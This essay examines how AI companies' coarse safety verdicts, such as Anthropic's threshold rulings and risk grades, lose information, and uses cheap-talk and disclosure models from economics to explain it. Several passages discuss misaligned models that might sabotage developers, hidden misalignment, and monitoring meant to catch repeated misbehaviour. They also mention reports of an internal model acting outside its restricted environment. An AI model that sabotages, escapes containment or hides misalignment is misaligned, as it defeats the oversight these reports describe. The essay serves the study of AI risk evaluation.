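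The determination also affected what Anthropic measured afterwards. In the February report, the column for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 contains the trial results for Opus 4, with a note that Anthropic didn't repeat the trial. Repeating it could hardly have changed anything at this threshold, since Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 safeguards. Without a new trial, readers must use less direct tests to judge whether Opus 4.6 gives would-be attackers more help. On one long virology task, it scored 0.912, above the ASL-3 line of 0.8.

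### The verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic again had trouble ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold, this time for automating the company's own research. A model would cross this threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

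The automated tests were no longer much use because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale, scoring at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. On a second set it scored 0.613, just over the "rule-out" line of 0.6. A score below 0.6 would have shown that the model wasn't equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but a higher score left the question open. The test designer set the line by judgement.

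Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a capability threshold. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. In its February report, Anthropic summarised the answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

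METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer staff could choose in Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and saw the survey questions. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

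METR's most damaging objection was that the answer options were too coarse. Sixteen people who each saw a 1 per cent chance would have ticked the same box as sixteen who each saw a 45 per cent chance, so the answers fit any risk from 0 to 50 per cent. Even the IPCC's "unlikely", which means below 33 per cent, is stricter. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting staff write in a percentage.

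The follow-up could also have skewed the results, because Anthropic checked only the answers that implied a higher risk. Someone who ticked "unlikely" after misunderstanding the question would have kept that answer. METR treated this as a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also criticised the survey's framing, because staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level out or in, and the crucial table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

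Anthropic counted one person's missing answer as a no, which METR (2026) rated as a significant issue in the first version of its review. After the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer. METR left the point out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The conclusions became firmer at each step after the survey. Fifteen answers of "under 50 per cent" became a statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic then concluded that the model was "not at (or very close to)" full automation of research, and finally that the risk of catastrophe was "very low".

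The last step is plausible, because a dangerous ability doesn't always lead to a catastrophe. If there were a 40 per cent chance that the model had the ability, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it did, the overall risk would be 0.4 per cent. But Anthropic gave no figure for the second probability. It wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

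METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of automated research in any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. A reader who saw only the verdict would therefore have judged the risk correctly but greatly overestimated the strength of Anthropic's published evidence.

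Anthropic limited how much its judgement mattered in practice. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the research threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic wrote the case anyway. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* explains that it did so to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments of ability.

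In 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold and treated it as crossed. In 2026 it was less sure than it wanted to be, but declared the threshold not crossed. Both times, it took much the same precautions as it would have if the model had crossed. Someone who compared only the two verdicts would think that what the company knew differed far more than it did.

### From safety levels to written arguments

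Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement. Earlier versions had matched future levels of ability to lists of required controls. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make. It had already conceded in March 2025 that thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. It now uses the ASL labels only as names for existing safeguards.

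| Version | Date | Change that matters for verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a sixfold buffer in testing |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A case that the model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold replaces the buffer and fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk reports replace lists of controls for future levels |
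| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something |

The other reason for the rewrite was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that some promises Anthropic had made on its own became recommendations for the whole industry. The company thus began to explain its verdicts more fully while reducing what some of them required it to do, which was a loss for anyone who valued the thresholds as fixed commitments.

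Under version 3.4, a risk report must analyse the risk that each threat still poses after safeguards, discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk given competitors' models. It must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier descriptions. The policy prescribes no scale for the result, so staff may give a probability, a range or a single word.

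The system still uses thresholds, and a great deal can change without a model crossing one. Anthropic's models now cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If better methods and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective training compute by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

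In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies if AI tools speed up research while other sources of progress decline. Suppose effective compute would now grow only threefold a year without those tools, but still grows ninefold with them, as it always has. AI is then responsible for a large part of the progress, but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives grounds to expect more of the same, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. That purpose is reasonable, but readers can't learn from a "not crossed" verdict how far AI research already depends on AI.

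### One word for the estimate and the confidence

Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models, meaning ones that might sabotage their developers or users, in four documents between February and August 2026. It assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, and by June it had published a system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one later model.

| When | Document | Words for the risk |
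|---|---|---|
| February | First risk report | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April | Assessment of Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher" than before |
| By June | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "remains" low |
| August | Second risk report | Raised from "very low" to "low" |

In April the risk had increased but the grade was the same, so only the added phrase showed the change. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the risk "remains" low, although it had rated the risk "very low" in its last two assessments. It may have meant "low" in the ordinary sense, which includes "very low". Two months later, the difference between "low" and "very low" was the main news in the risk report.

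Other readers had similar trouble interpreting the rating for the risk from automated research. Anthropic's February report called this risk "low" in one passage and "very low" in the verdict, and its summary described all four main risks as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the second report, says the risk stayed at "low", with less conviction than before. A reader who started from the "very low" in the February verdict would call the same change an increase.

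Anthropic published the 186-page second report on 14 August 2026. It covers the company's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the higher misalignment rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's reasoning about the main pathways to disaster pointed to a "very low" risk, but the company assessed it as "only low due to increased uncertainty".

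The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents could have made Anthropic less sure of its reasoning. Greater doubt is also a legitimate reason to raise an estimate. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent if the company's argument is sound and 5 per cent if it contains a serious mistake. With a 2 per cent chance of a mistake, the overall risk is

$$0.98\times 0.1\%+0.02\times 5\%\approx 0.2\%.$$

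If the chance of a mistake rises to 10 per cent, the overall risk is

$$0.90\times 0.1\%+0.10\times 5\%\approx 0.6\%.$$

The risk triples although nobody has found the model to be more dangerous.

A "low" grade could reflect doubt about the argument or a well-understood risk of 0.6 per cent, and the two call for different responses. If the argument is in doubt, better tests might bring the estimate back down to 0.1 per cent or raise it to 5 per cent. If the risk is well understood, more testing is a waste and the company needs stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which made the distinction clear. In August it explained the role of uncertainty in the text, but the grade itself no longer showed which case applied.

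The argument behind the August rating looks more mathematical than any in the February report. Anthropic divided the risk from its eight main pathways into three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that shows up almost everywhere, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular situations. Each contributes the product of three factors, so the total is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i\,h_i\,m_i,$$

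where $p_i$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $m_i$ is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the values that Anthropic gives these factors, all in words rather than numbers. For misalignment that the company knows about, the probability is high, while the expected harm and the unprevented share are both low. For unknown misalignment that appears everywhere, the probability is very low and the unprevented share is "somewhat low", but the post found no value for the expected harm.

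Multiplying these words together can't give a precise result. If each "low" could mean anything from 1 to 10 per cent of some worst case, the product of two of them lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent, a hundredfold range. If a factor is missing, even a range can't be calculated. The formula is still useful because critics can see which factor to dispute. Mowshowitz, for instance, rejects the claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm from pervasive misalignment. He argues that if the company had failed to notice such misalignment, it would be unlikely to have protected itself against it.

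Finer grades would not have prevented every error. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It then revised its February verdict of "very low but not negligible" on known chemical and biological weapons. A percentage would also have been wrong in February, because the company hadn't yet noticed that the filters were off.

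### A threshold with new wording

A verdict's meaning can also change when a company rewrites the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once applied to models that could "significantly help" a team to develop them. Since 26 May 2026 it has applied only to models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main obstacle.

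A model crosses the threshold in Anthropic's new test if it enables a well-resourced team to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. The weapon must be capable of causing harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

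This definition is much easier to apply than "significantly help", which doesn't specify how much help is significant, but it is also harder to meet. A model that halved the time such a team needed but still left it dependent on a specialist would arguably have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. The Next Web points out this gap in the August report, where Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help but concludes that they don't meet the threshold.

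In February, Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give such help to well-resourced teams. The verdict was "not crossed" both times, so anyone who read only the verdicts would have missed that the models had become more capable and that the standard had changed.

Anthropic said it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern", and it logged the change publicly. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing a scarce expert is a sensible main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it is plainly dangerous but technically below it. If he is right, a verdict is better evidence of a company's decision than of its model's capabilities.

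### Uncertain verdicts at OpenAI and in Shanghai

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" GPT-6 Astra meeting the threshold. It announced 25 days later that the model "meets" it, so readers could tell when OpenAI had moved from uncertainty to a finding. By contrast, Anthropic was still saying in February 2026 that it had been unable to rule out the need for stronger safeguards for Opus 4.

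Neither company attached a probability to its uncertain verdict, and "cannot rule out" is particularly hard to interpret without one. Whether a company can rule out that its model has crossed a threshold depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. If two companies have equally capable models, but one uses difficult new tests and the other uses old tests that every recent model passes, only the first may be able to rule it out. The second company's announcement would sound more alarming only because the company knows less about its model.

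Adding categories to a verdict preserves more information only if models fall into different ones. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts risks into three coloured zones in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Green allows routine release with continued monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development or release. A yellow line gives early warning of the red line, much as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds do.

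Three well-placed grades can preserve considerably more information than a pass-fail split. But when the laboratory evaluated recent models from several developers in 2025, it put none in the red zone. All of them were green for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research, and most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, so the colours did little to distinguish the models within each of those areas.

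For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. Anthropic had the same kind of problem with Opus 4. An additional grade creates another boundary, and models can also be too close to that one to classify confidently.

### What readers can recover from the long documents

One could reply that the verdict is only a summary, and that anyone unhappy with "low" can read the system cards and the 186 pages it summarizes.

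Outsiders can look beyond a verdict when a company publishes the results behind it. The figures from the Opus 4 trial are public, so anyone can calculate that the threshold of 2.8 fell within the margin of error. Readers of the August report can also compare models that received the same verdict. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it didn't have to, "some of it rather alarming".

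Details of the 16-person survey were spread across several sources. The February report mentions the 50 per cent cut-off, so an attentive reader could have worked out that the answers proved little about smaller risks. The fact that five people had first answered differently appeared in the separate system card for Opus 4.6. The wording of the survey and the missing answer became public through METR, which had access to unpublished material. The single sentence in the risk report gave readers no reason to look for any of these details.

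Anthropic had no agreed probability of a catastrophe from automated research to publish, but it could have published the range of its staff's estimates, which would have shown how far they disagreed. The sixteen answers to a survey that let people write in a percentage could also have been published in a single line, and each reader could have decided how much weight to give them.

A company could count or look up some of the other information that its verdict leaves out. In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. He asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its restricted environment. That number matters for the August rating because Anthropic assumed in its argument that its monitoring would catch a model that repeatedly misbehaved. Anthropic replied on 24 August,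 ten days after publishing its risk report, but did not address the question, according to a second letter from Casar (2026).

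## Why an evaluator with a stake in the outcome sends few messages

A company may leave a number out of a letter or a risk report for many harmless reasons, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it had a motive. Economists have worked out that if an evaluator wants readers to worry even a little less than the evidence warrants, and readers know this, they can't take her exact figures at face value. They can believe her only when she reports in a few broad categories, which leaves both her and her readers worse off.

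### An informed sender with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is about a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the receiver can't verify it. The two sides want somewhat different decisions, and both know how much their preferences differ.

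Suppose that the sender is an evaluator who has found out a model's true risk $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1 where every value is equally likely beforehand. A reader hears her message and decides to treat the risk as $a$. The reader wants $a$ to equal $\theta$. The evaluator wants it to be lower by a fixed amount $b$, her bias, perhaps because she works for the developer or hopes for another contract. Each side's loss is the squared distance between $a$ and what that side wants:

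$$\text{reader: }(a-\theta)^2,\qquad \text{evaluator: }(a-\theta+b)^2.$$

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the reader at first believes exact figures. An evaluator who finds a risk of 0.6 will report 0.5, because the reader will then do exactly what she wants. A reader who expects this will add 0.1 to every figure, so the evaluator will report 0.4 instead, and so on. No correction solves the problem, because whenever the reader can work out the true risk from the message, the evaluator gains by sending the message the reader would take to mean a risk 0.1 lower.

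Coarse reports remove the temptation to lie because the available lies are bigger than the evaluator wants. Suppose there are only two messages, and the reader treats the risk as 0.35 after one and 0.85 after the other. An evaluator who finds a risk of 0.8 wants the reader to treat it as 0.7. Neither message produces that, but 0.85 is much closer to it than 0.35, so she sends the more alarming message.

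The same reasoning explains why the categories are unbroken intervals. Take any two responses that her messages can produce, $u$ and a higher one $v$. She prefers $v$ if the level she wants, $\theta-b$, is above the midpoint between them, and $u$ if it is below. So there is a single cut-off, $m$, and she chooses $v$ only when the risk is above it and $u$ only when the risk is below it.

The two responses must also differ by at least $2b$. A reader who receives the message for $v$ knows that the risk is at least $m$, so $v$ is at least $m$. The midpoint of the two responses is $m-b$, so $v$ lies at least $b$ above it and at least $2b$ above the lower response. With a bias of 0.1, no more than six responses could fit between 0 and 1, and the true limit is lower. Utgoff (2005), in *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game*, gives a general proof that only finitely many responses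 are possible, provided that the two sides never agree on the best decision. The theorem that such interval reports exist is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in its original proof and replaced it.

### How many messages survive

Suppose that $N$ messages divide the scale at the cut-offs $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1$. A reader who learns only that the risk is between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$ does best to choose the midpoint. At each cut-off, the evaluator must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so the level she wants has to be halfway between the two midpoints:

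$$t_i-b=\frac12\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2}+\frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging this gives

$$t_{i+1}-t_i=(t_i-t_{i-1})-4b,$$

so each interval is $4b$ shorter than the one below it. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives the same rule step by step. If the top interval has length $w$, the lengths add up to

$$Nw+4b\,(0+1+\dots+(N-1))=Nw+2N(N-1)b=1.$$

The top interval needs a positive length, so the largest usable number of messages is the largest $N$ for which $2N(N-1)b<1$.

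The reader's loss follows from the lengths. In an interval of length $\ell$, the average squared error is $\ell^2/12$, and the risk falls in that interval with probability $\ell$. Adding up $\ell^3/12$ over all the intervals gives

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is the loss from $N$ equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the bias makes them unequal.

With a bias of 0.1, two messages pass the test (0.4 is less than 1) and three fail it (1.2 is more than 1). The two intervals have lengths of 0.7 and 0.3, so if the messages are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the evaluator will call 70 per cent of models acceptable. The reader's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without a report. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) covers the opposite case, in which the sender wants a higher response, and gets the same loss with a cut at 0.3.

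| Bias | Usable messages | Cut-offs | Share of models in the lowest category | Reader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 100% | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 53% | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | six, the lowest at 0.26 | 26% | 0.003 |

The bias both limits the evaluator to two messages and makes the line between them too lenient. An unbiased evaluator who could use only two messages would draw the line at 0.5, and the reader's loss would be 0.021. The limit to two messages therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 0.031 loss, and the lenient line accounts for the rest.

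The categories are widest at the low-risk end, where readers have most reason to doubt the evaluator, and narrowest at the high-risk end, where she speaks against her own interest. OpenAI's scale is similar in that it has no grades below High, but the company's stated reason for dropping the lower levels would lead to the same scale without any bias.

In this model, a message means whatever set of findings leads the sender to choose it, so the choice of words doesn't matter. Dean points out that the sender could use the names of football teams. A reader who knows the sender's bias will understand "acceptable" as "anywhere up to 0.7". A reader who takes the word at face value will underestimate the risk, but the model doesn't include such readers.

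The evaluator doesn't benefit from her bias on average. The reader responds to each category with its average risk, so across all models the responses average out to the true average risk. The evaluator's expected loss is therefore always the reader's plus $b^2$. Her loss is about 0.041 with two messages, but would be only 0.01 if she could report exactly and readers believed her. She would prefer to be honest in general, but she has an incentive to shade the figure in each particular case, and readers know this.

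The model also always has an equilibrium in which the reader ignores every message, so the evaluator has no reason to make them informative. An equilibrium is an arrangement that neither side gains by abandoning alone. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

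### How well the model fits safety evaluation

Nobody has measured an AI evaluator's bias, $b$, so we can't use the model to predict how many grades a safety report should have. The expert survey by Schuett and colleagues gives a reason to expect some bias but doesn't estimate its size.

The limit on the number of messages also depends on the scale having two ends. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2020) shows that if risk follows a bell curve with no upper or lower limit, equilibria exist with any number of messages, however large the bias. But neighbouring responses must still be at least $2b$ apart, which is a full standard deviation if the bias is half of one, so most of the extra messages describe extreme cases that hardly ever occur.

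Readers often don't know whether an evaluator is biased. Blume and colleagues describe Morgan and Stocken's version of the model, in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is biased. An unbiased sender can then report exact findings only at the end of the scale that a biased sender would want to avoid. In safety evaluation, an honest evaluator can convincingly give a precise figure for a severe risk, but her precise figure for a low risk is less convincing because a biased evaluator would like to send the same message. This is a serious problem for an honest company whose models are safe.

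A sender can report more precisely when it deals with the same receiver repeatedly. In a single round, exact reports are possible only if the bias is zero. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines repeated rounds between the same two parties. If both care enough about the future, the sender can reveal everything in return for a compromise, in which the receiver moves up to halfway towards what the sender wants. With a bias of 0.1, a regulator would act as if each risk were at most 0.05 lower than it is. The resulting loss would be no more than 0.0025, less than a tenth of the loss from the two-message report.

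Crawford and Sobel's sender already has her information, whereas evaluators must spend resources on tests. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models a sender who decides how much to find out and then reports everything she has learned. She runs coarser tests because there is little point in gathering detail that readers wouldn't believe. A report could then include everything the evaluator learned and still tell readers little. Anthropic's decision not to repeat its weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6 had this effect, although bias need not have been the reason.

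An evaluator may tell less to readers who run their own tests, even though those readers should be harder to mislead. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) modeled a receiver who has some imperfect evidence of their own and found that this evidence can make the sender's categories less informative.

### When readers can check the evidence

Outsiders can check much of what evaluators know, so reporting it is not cheap talk. For example, others can try to reproduce a benchmark score on a released model, and a company that invents one risks being caught. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. This small change to the cheap-talk model nearly reverses its result.

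If an evaluator wants readers to think the risk is as low as possible, her cheap talk conveys no information, because she would always choose the most reassuring message. Now suppose she has a verifiable result, again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and can publish it or stay silent. If readers treated silence as average, at 0.5, she would publish every result below 0.5. Silence would then mean a result between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, so she would also publish everything below 0.75. That would raise the average for silence to 0.875, and so on until only the worst result stayed hidden. Economists call this process unravelling, and it reveals everything to readers because they treat silence as bad news.

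The argument fails if silence might have an innocent cause. Suppose that the evaluator has a result with probability $q$ and otherwise has nothing to publish, and that readers can't tell which. She will hide any result worse than $x$, the level at which readers treat silence. For readers to be right on average, $x$ must equal the average risk among all the silent cases:

$$x=\frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac12+q(1-x)\cdot\frac{1+x}{2}}{(1-q)+q(1-x)}.$$

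If she has a result half the time, $x$ is 0.59 and she hides the worst 41 per cent of results. Even if she has one nine times out of ten, $x$ is 0.76 and she can hide the worst 24 per cent. A little doubt about whether an evaluator has a result therefore lets her hide many bad ones.

Redaction creates the same kind of doubt. A company may black out a biology result because it is alarming, or because the details would help someone build a weapon. If a fixed share of redactions are made for reasons unrelated to how bad the result is, the same equation applies. Anthropic's rule requires it to disclose when it has redacted something, so readers at least know that information is missing, but they still have to guess why.

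Readers also can't interpret silence about something they've never heard of, such as the changed answers in Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6.

A sender who can publish only part of the evidence can also slant it by choosing which part. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who knows many true findings and passes on one of her choice. She is tempted to pick one slightly more favourable than readers expect. Readers allow for this, which pushes her towards more extreme and less typical findings. But she also wants to inform readers, and extreme findings are less informative, so she stops short of the most extreme ones. Something similar could happen when a company picks a few results out of hundreds for the summary that most people read.

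Real evaluation reports contain both scores that others can check and judgements that others can't reproduce. We would expect an evaluator with a stake in the outcome to publish detailed scores but coarse judgements, and companies' system cards and risk reports mostly fit this pattern. This is only weak evidence of bias, because the companies' policies call for coarse judgements anyway.

Many claims fall somewhere in between. A company could lie about them, but might later face lawsuits or lose trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies such cases. Blume and colleagues note that when lying is costly, exact reports are still possible if the range of possible findings is unlimited. Penalties for false safety statements could therefore improve even statements that nobody can check at the time.

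### What a second evaluator adds

Two evaluators who know the same thing can keep each other honest. Suppose both have found the exact risk and report it separately, and the reader assumes the maximum risk if their reports disagree. Then neither can gain by understating the risk on her own, even if both would like readers to worry less.

*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) extends this to experts who choose their own tests. The reader can't tell which expert lied when their reports conflict, so the method needs a response that both experts dislike whatever the truth is. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response exists when the experts share the same interests and use the test that suits them best. However, both experts must run the same test, because evaluators running unrelated tests can disagree without either of them lying. Duplicating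 a test therefore makes lying easier to detect, but it gives readers less information than unrelated tests would if the evaluators were honest.

The order of the reports also matters. Valsecchi's (2018) survey, *Learning from Experts*, describes Krishna and Morgan's result that the reader never learns the whole truth if two perfectly informed experts speak in public one after the other. A second opinion always helps, though, if the two experts are biased in opposite directions. Anthropic's external reviewers speak second, because they read a nearly finished risk report before they comment. Asking them for their own estimate of the risk before they see the company's would come closer to having both report at the same time.

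The most optimistic result is by Marco Battaglini, who showed in 2002 that a reader can learn everything from two perfectly informed experts, however biased they are, if the question has more than one dimension. The reader asks each expert only about something they have no reason to mislead about. Suppose one evaluator helped to build a model's safeguards and wants them to look strong, while another helped to train the model and wants its dangerous abilities to look minor. The reader can ask the first about the abilities and the second about the safeguards. This wouldn't work with two employees of the same company who both only want the release to go ahead.

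Battaglini himself found two years later that if each expert's observations contain independent errors, no number of experts is enough for full revelation. The reader then needs several opinions on every question to average out the errors, including opinions from people with a reason to mislead. This limit applies to safety evaluators because their tests are noisy.

According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, adding senders, such as evaluators, can leave the reader with less information when publishing verifiable evidence costs money, because each sender may disclose less if others might disclose it instead. When hiding or falsifying evidence costs money, one sender's openness can encourage the others to disclose. A regulator that wants several evaluators to publish should therefore reduce the cost of publishing evidence and raise the cost of concealing it.

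### Reporting rules that the evaluator can't change

An evaluator who could bind herself to a reporting rule before seeing the results would instead promise exact reports. Under any rule that the reader knows, her expected loss is the reader's plus $b^2$, so the best rule for her is also the best one for the reader. Li and Zhu (2023), in *On the Price of Transparency*, conclude more generally that a sender never does worse by announcing her rule and sticking to it than by keeping it private.

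If the evaluator could report only pass or fail, she would promise before seeing the result to draw the line at 0.5. Readers would see the same two verdicts, but their expected loss would fall from 0.031 to 0.021. How much readers learn from a pass-fail verdict therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator could have moved the line after seeing the result.

Binding rules don't always lead to honesty, though. Suppose that 60 per cent of models are safe, a regulator approves a model only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be safe, and the evaluator cares only about getting approval. Her best rule is to pass every safe model and one in six of the dangerous ones. Out of 300 models, she passes 180 safe ones and 20 dangerous ones, so a model that passes is exactly 90 per cent likely to be safe and the regulator approves it. She has published her rule and followed it, but the regulator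 is no better off than if it had refused every release.

*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) studies such evaluators when they have only $k$ messages, as with credit ratings or hygiene scores. When the reader chooses between a safe default and several risky options, and the evaluator can't always steer the reader away from the default, the evaluator's best rule again leaves the reader only just willing to take each risky option. The evaluator never needs more messages than the reader has options, so two are enough when the reader is a regulator that can only approve or refuse.

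Aybas and Turkel also show that one more message can raise the sender's payoff by at most $2/(k-1)$ times what she gets with $k$ messages. A third message can therefore add at most 200 per cent, a fourth at most 100 per cent, and a twelfth at most 20 per cent. These limits apply only to the sender, and the reader's gain may be much smaller or larger.

Frontier safety policies only partly bind evaluators. OpenAI sets its indicative test scores in advance but leaves the final decision to judgement, and Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold less than three months before reporting that its models had not crossed it. Neither fact shows that a company adjusted its standard to get the verdict it wanted, but readers who can't rule that out have to treat "acceptable" as covering a wider range of cases than the published rule implies.

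## Why concern for reputation coarsens honest experts' reports

An evaluator with no stake in whether a company releases its model may still hold back what she found. In reputational cheap talk, the expert wants only to be thought competent or honest, and readers judge her by comparing her report with what they later learn. When danger is unlikely to begin with, an honest warning will probably look like a mistake, so even an expert who wants a reputation for accuracy may withhold it.

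### Why an evaluator suppresses a warning

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who privately observes a signal about some fact and sends a message to a reader. At the start, neither of them knows whether the expert is good. The reader later learns the fact and works out how likely the expert is to be good, and the expert cares only about that final judgment.

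Suppose that 1 per cent of models are dangerous. Half of all evaluators are good, and their tests give the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The other half are poor, and their tests are right 50 per cent of the time, like a coin toss. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind she is can therefore expect to be right 70 per cent of the time. If her tests indicate danger, the probability that the model really is dangerous is

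$$\frac{0.01\times 0.7}{0.01\times 0.7+0.99\times 0.3}\approx 2.3\%.$$

Safe models are so common that most danger signals are false alarms. Suppose readers take an expert's report at face value. Her reputation is the probability that she is good, which starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.45/0.70, or 0.64, if her report proves right, and falls to 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, if it proves wrong.

| Her report after a danger signal | Reputation if the model is dangerous (2.3%) | Reputation if it is safe (97.7%) | Expected reputation |
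|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| "Safe" | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

So she says "safe" even after a danger signal. Publishing the figure of 2.3 per cent wouldn't help her, because readers would infer that she had seen a danger signal, and those come mostly from poor evaluators. Once readers realise that she says "safe" whatever she finds, they learn nothing from her report and her reputation stays at 0.5.

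This silence leaves readers worse off. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an incident does 100 units of harm and that a reader can prevent it with a safeguard that costs 1.5 units. With honest reports, the reader would buy the safeguard after "danger" but not after "safe", when the risk is only 0.43 per cent, and would lose 0.76 units on average. Without honest reports, the reader never buys it and loses 1 unit on average.

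The evaluator reports honestly only if her tests can change which answer is more likely. If her tests are right 70 per cent of the time, she reports honestly only when the prior probability of danger is between 30 and 70 per cent. Better tests widen this range, but they must be right 99 per cent of the time on average before she would report a danger with a prior probability of 1 per cent.

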